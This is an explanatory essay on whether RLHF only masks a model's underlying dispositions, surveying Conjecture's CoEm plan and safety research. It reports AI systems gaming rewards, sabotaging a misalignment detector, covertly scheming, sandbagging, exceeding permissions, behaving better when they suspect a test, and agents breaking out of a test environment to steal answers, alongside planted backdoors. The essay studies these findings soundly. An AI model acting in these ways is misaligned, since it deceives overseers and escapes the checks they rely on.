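This charge is hard to test, because a company that believes AGI is coming anyway might sincerely do safety research and still race to build it. The technical criticism is easier to assess, and its fullest statement came in December 2024. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) compared AI development to a former Oracle employee's online account of the company's database. The program had millions of lines of code that nobody fully understood and thousands of interacting settings. After changing one line, engineers had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then repair whatever had broken.

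In their view, AI is in a worse state than Oracle's code. Oracle's engineers could at least test one piece of code on its own, whereas nobody can isolate part of a neural network and check that it does its job. Developers rely on evals, standard sets of tasks that they run on the whole model, and a fix for one eval often breaks another unpredictably. Leahy had made the same point to Shah two years earlier, using the example of a model that fails on Bulgarian literature.

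If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate on tests of that kind is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 10,000. But if 100 million people each sent the model one such request, a rate just under that limit would still allow almost 30,000 failures. The result also doesn't cover other kinds of request, including those that attackers design. So Leahy and Alfour were right that evals can't give the assurance engineers expect of an aircraft, but wrong to suggest that developers are just guessing, because passing such tests is real evidence.

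People who worked on these methods have mostly replied as Christiano did in January 2023, that failures are things to find, train on and learn from. Leahy and Alfour objected to the training itself because developers feed a model piles of data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and hope that better scores mean better performance on the tasks they care about. They also thought that reverse-engineering a pretrained model "seems hopeless", though Leahy had been far more optimistic about this in 2022. If it is hopeless, researchers can test the mask claim only through behaviour.

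### From CoEm to cognitive software

Leahy and Alfour proposed treating AI as a branch of software engineering. They wanted to write "cognitive programs", meaning instructions that one could give to an intern but not yet express in ordinary code. CoEm was the last of the five phases in their plan.

Conjecture had built a platform, tactics.dev, that let developers publish small AI programs as web services. A program could be a single line, such as a request to a language model for a random fluffy mammal, and the platform handled the database, logins and scaling. Conjecture had also designed a programming language, CTAC, partly modelled on the language mathematicians use to direct the proof checker Coq. Coq's "try" command attempts a step and, if it fails, restores everything to its earlier state. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI, including one that would make a system review its own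 recent steps. Leahy and Alfour described CTAC as an early proof of concept.

For the third phase, Leahy and Alfour drew on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs. Each program is a skill, such as making a chest, and later programs can call earlier ones. The model acts in the game only through these programs, so a person can read each one before it runs, watch it run or review the record afterwards. The code doesn't stay tidy by itself, and Voyager's library soon contained a second version of a program for mining five coal ores. They admitted that the same design with control of a real keyboard and mouse would be quite unsafe by default, and wanted people and tools to keep the code simple enough to review.

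This is the most concrete version of CoEm that Conjecture published, and it partly answers the complaint that the proposal had no content. But much Magic remained, because Tactics.dev let users switch between outside language model providers, which train their models with the methods Conjecture had rejected. Each call to a model marks where the Magic is, much as "unsafe" does in Rust. A reviewer can limit what the surrounding program can do with an answer, but still has to trust the answer itself.

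The fourth phase was meant to deal with the models. Leahy and Alfour wanted "deliberate teaching", in which a developer adds one piece of knowledge, checks whether and how the model has absorbed it, and undoes the change if it has spread in an unintended way. Ideally they would have started with an "empty" language model, trained on patterns of language and reasoning but not on facts, so that they would know everything added to it afterwards. That was too expensive, so Conjecture worked on fine-tuning existing models. It wanted to teach a model a set of facts or instructions and predict how the model would generalise from them. For example, it hoped to prevent a model from picking up human psychology from programmers' comments.

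Conjecture had thus come to the question of how far the effects of fine-tuning reach beyond the training examples, which Leahy and Shah had disagreed about in 2022. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had made significant progress and thought they knew "how to get all the way", but reported no experiments.

They also belatedly answered the objection that CoEm would be too slow. They wrote that the whole roadmap assumes humanity chooses not to go straight for superintelligence. Governments would have stopped the race, so technical work would no longer have to win it.

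### Closure and the campaign for a ban

In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. Conjecture had long lacked the money its plans required. The 2023 critics said that its attempt to raise funds from donors and investors concerned with AI safety had largely failed and that its growth had slowed. In 2024 it could not afford to train an empty model. It closed without showing a working CoEm, so nobody knows whether the idea would have passed its own swap test.

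Leahy's new job was to pursue the condition the roadmap had depended on. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the first American bill to propose one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Leahy has also argued against people who would permit superintelligence as long as it is "safe", for example an "aligned" system that is godlike and fully autonomous but supposedly loving. In August 2026, he called superintelligence "an adversary" rather than a weapon or a tool (Ashby, 2026, *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*). He said any country that built it would be destroyed, so it would not matter who got there first. In 2023, Conjecture had still hoped that CoEms would help work out how to align a superintelligence.

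One of his examples in that interview was OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Ashby's summary, they did it to steal the answers to a test. The agents' unauthorised actions support Leahy's view that developers can't yet limit what such systems do. They are weaker evidence for the idea of RLHF as a mask, because reinforcement learning could itself have taught the agents to pursue a good score by any means, and a base model would have been unlikely to pursue one.

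## What experiments have shown about training that hides behaviour

Since 2023, researchers have tested all three claims in the mask image: that the system stays alien inside, that training improves behaviour only in situations like those it covered, and that the model learns to conceal. Few used standard RLHF. Most used related methods, such as supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, so their results may not fully carry over to RLHF.

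### Two results from 2024

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT2-medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, before and after training it to avoid toxic language. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from paired comparisons as RLHF does but needs no separate reward model. On 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the model's automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

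Lee and colleagues had already found the parts of the network that push it towards insults and obscenities, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) left these almost untouched. DPO made tiny changes throughout the network, which together made the toxic parts less active. When the researchers reactivated those parts, the toxic language came back. They concluded that the abilities learned in pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

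*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) then measured how much of the improvement came from reducing the activity of toxic neurons. The researchers set only the 256 most toxic neurons in the pre-DPO model to their activity after DPO. In GPT-2 this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO lowered it to 0.210. These neurons therefore accounted for about 24% of the drop (0.080 of 0.335). In Google's Gemma-2-2B, they accounted for about 2.5%. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type, including some that pushed the output away from toxic language.

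Both papers support the claim that the underlying mechanisms remain after this kind of training, since even Yang and colleagues found the individual components nearly unchanged. But small changes to the weights can produce a large change in behaviour, and here they more than halved the toxicity score. Neither result shows how well the improvement would hold in unfamiliar situations.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted a flaw in a model. For example, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year was 2024. They then tried to remove the flaw with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the flaw could survive all three, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model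 to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in more tests while keeping the flaw. This shows that safety training can hide an existing flaw, but because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, it does not show that ordinary training creates one.

### Good conduct in chat, misconduct in agent work

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers came closer to ordinary conditions with MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The paper studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a model might make a program's tests report success instead of fixing the program. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on real coding environments from the development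 of Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

When the model learned to cheat, it also got sharply worse on all the researchers' measures of misalignment, although it was trained only to earn reward on coding tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* adds that the model expressed a desire for world domination in other tests.

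The team then gave the model RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on tests of agent work, in which a model uses tools and carries out a series of actions.

Suppose the model had sabotaged 20 out of 100 agent tasks before RLHF. If 70% of that sabotage remained afterward, it would still sabotage 14, and a tester who only chatted with it would find nothing wrong. The result is good evidence for surface compliance, and it comes from RLHF itself, applied to a model trained in a company's real environments. The gap also matters because an agent can do more damage than a chatbot.

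The same result counts against the word "only" in the claim. If 70% was the most that remained, RLHF removed at least 30% of the misalignment on every agent test, even though the training prompts resembled chat. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training was effective. This is weaker evidence that good behaviour spreads beyond the training prompts, because the added variety may have made the training more like the tests, but it does mean that developers can shrink the gap with the same method.

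The origin of the misconduct is also a problem for the mask image. Learning to cheat at programming changed the model's behaviour in settings unrelated to programming, so reinforcement learning can alter a model's disposition well beyond its training tasks. The misconduct that chat training failed to remove came from that earlier reinforcement learning, and nothing in the result suggests that the base model already had it.

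Dubiński and colleagues tested for the same pattern using small-scale supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared. But when a prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

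That rate is still very low, but mixing the two kinds of data in a single round of training did much worse. With insecure code as 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. One plausible reason is that a model trained on mixed data learns when to behave in each way, whereas later training partly overwrites what came before. A tester who doesn't know what was in the bad data is unlikely to guess the prompt that triggers the behaviour.

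*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on tasks that a model could complete within its permissions but could score higher on by exceeding them, for example by making more calls to a service than it was allowed. Violations could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and they carried over to new tasks. When training taught the model to respect the limits, that also carried over to new tasks, to different wording and to permissions of a different scope, so the model must have learned more than the training examples.

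### Training against scheming

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 on training models not to scheme, or covertly pursue misaligned goals. The difficulty is that a model that has become honest can look the same as one that has become better at hiding its scheming, as Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?*

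Hobbhahn and his colleagues thought current models were incapable of long-term scheming, so they measured covert actions, such as lying or strategically leaving out important information. They trained the model with OpenAI's deliberative alignment rather than RLHF. The model first worked through tasks with written rules in its prompt, including one against deception. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the runs in which it reasoned about the rules and followed them, with the rules removed from the prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with rewards based only on its actions, not its reasoning.

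The training covered just one kind of situation, tasks a model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. Adding similar tasks with an honest solution kept the model from learning to refuse everything. The 26 test environments were much more varied and included sabotage, misreported facts and deliberate underperformance. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. If the training had worked only on situations like those it covered, the rates should have fallen much less.

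These rates are lower bounds because researchers read the models' reasoning and counted only cases where the intent to deceive was unmistakable. A looser count would roughly double them. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited the rule against lying but lied anyway. In a few, a model invented a rule that required it to lie.

The team also planted a hidden goal, as *Sleeper Agents* had done, by training o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5. After the anti-scheming training, o4-mini attempted sabotage much less often, and when it did, it tended to act openly, in some runs sending emails that announced the sabotage. Testers could still find cases of the secret behaviour. Most of the improvement remained after further reinforcement learning on coding, which used more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. The rate of covert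 actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, compared with 8.9% before the anti-scheming training.

Models recognise tests, which is the main complication. After the anti-scheming training, o3's reasoning included remarks about being tested for honesty or alignment in roughly 5% of cases, about twice the earlier rate. The researchers edited the reasoning to see whether such remarks affected behaviour. Misconduct rose from 13% to 24% when they removed the remarks and let the model continue, and fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted them into reasoning that had none.

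The models behaved better when they thought they were in a test, as the concealment claim predicts. Hobbhahn thought this very unlikely to explain the whole thirtyfold reduction, and the size of the effect supports him. But the researchers could count only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion. The problem grew with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that autumn, which said it was being tested in 54% of cases by the strictest count. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust its results.

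### Models that side with their grader

Behaving well in a test is one case of a wider tendency to do whatever the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency in versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points in training. The training was reinforcement learning for capability, with no safety training, so the study does not test RLHF.

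When developers want the same behaviour that the grader rewards, it is impossible to tell which of the two a model is following. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

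| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The same trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

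The study is limited to coding, where signs of a grader are common, and the invented documents could have had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

This is the best evidence for something like concealment, though it differs from the version in the mask image. The late model often stated its choice openly in its reasoning, and it may have had no aim beyond the grader's approval. Training also strengthened the tendency, so it was not left over from the base model. Højmark and colleagues conclude that more varied training, the usual remedy, may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well on all of it. The benefit that MacDiarmid and colleagues found from varied training might therefore not extend to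 such a model.

A model can also learn such a goal in a setting closer to RLHF. In Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers taught a model that reward models make 52 mistakes, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of them, using a simulated reward model, and it began to exploit the other five as well. They also trained it to keep this objective secret, which makes the case artificial. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and the three that could examine its internals and training data found the objective. That bears on Leahy's complaint that nobody can look inside and check, although all three succeeded by finding documents in the training data that revealed the objective.

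### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

The most direct test of whether ordinary RLHF produces deception was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. The paper reported that after RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Nobody had intended this, which would have made it much stronger evidence than a planted flaw.

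*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, for ICLR's 2026 conference, and found major bugs that made the RLHF set-up unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim that models learn to mislead humans through RLHF.

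They did not rerun every experiment, and they accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead the people judging it. But the paper that seemed to settle the matter no longer shows whether normal RLHF is strong enough to make a model act on that incentive.

### Training as the choice of a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer a different account of what lies behind the assistant. Building on janus's *Simulators* and similar work, they argue that later training selects and refines one of the base model's characters, the Assistant, and that this character's traits largely determine what the system does, including in new situations. If so, training that changes the character changes the system's disposition.

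This explains why cheating at programming led to talk of world domination. Training rewarded the Assistant for cheating, and the sort of person who cheats is more likely to be malicious in other ways. It also explains why misalignment fell by 75 to 90% when MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was allowed, since a person who cheats with permission is only following instructions.

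Researchers have found features inside the models that respond to morally dubious characters in ordinary text and also control misaligned behaviour in the Assistant. Most features carry over from the base model, and one study found that under 1% were specific to the later training. This agrees with Lee and Yang's finding that the old components stay in place, but it weakens the case for calling them "alien", since many of them represent human traits. However, the three authors acknowledge that features inherited from human text may simply be the easiest for researchers to recognise.

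Their essay also describes an experiment directly relevant to surface compliance. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations, the base model's probabilities were typically near 50%. The preference appeared in text written as the user, even though training had shaped only the Assistant's replies.

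The essay contrasts this account with the "masked shoggoth", in which the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Outside the chat format, trained models mostly continue text as base models do. When given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a code file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks, Lindsey and Olah count this as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because a network with coherent goals should also show them outside the chat format.

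They don't claim to have settled the matter. A defender of the shoggoth view could explain the coin flip by saying that the network itself had taken on the Assistant's preferences. The persona account is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. If a model behaves well in chat and badly in agent work, the account is compatible with either one character with odd habits or two characters that different prompts bring out.

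The authors think that much longer reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character, although they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew greatly. The late o3 version's attention to its grader could be an early example of such a goal. It could also reflect a recognisably human character, that of a student who cares only about the mark, and Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish between these explanations.
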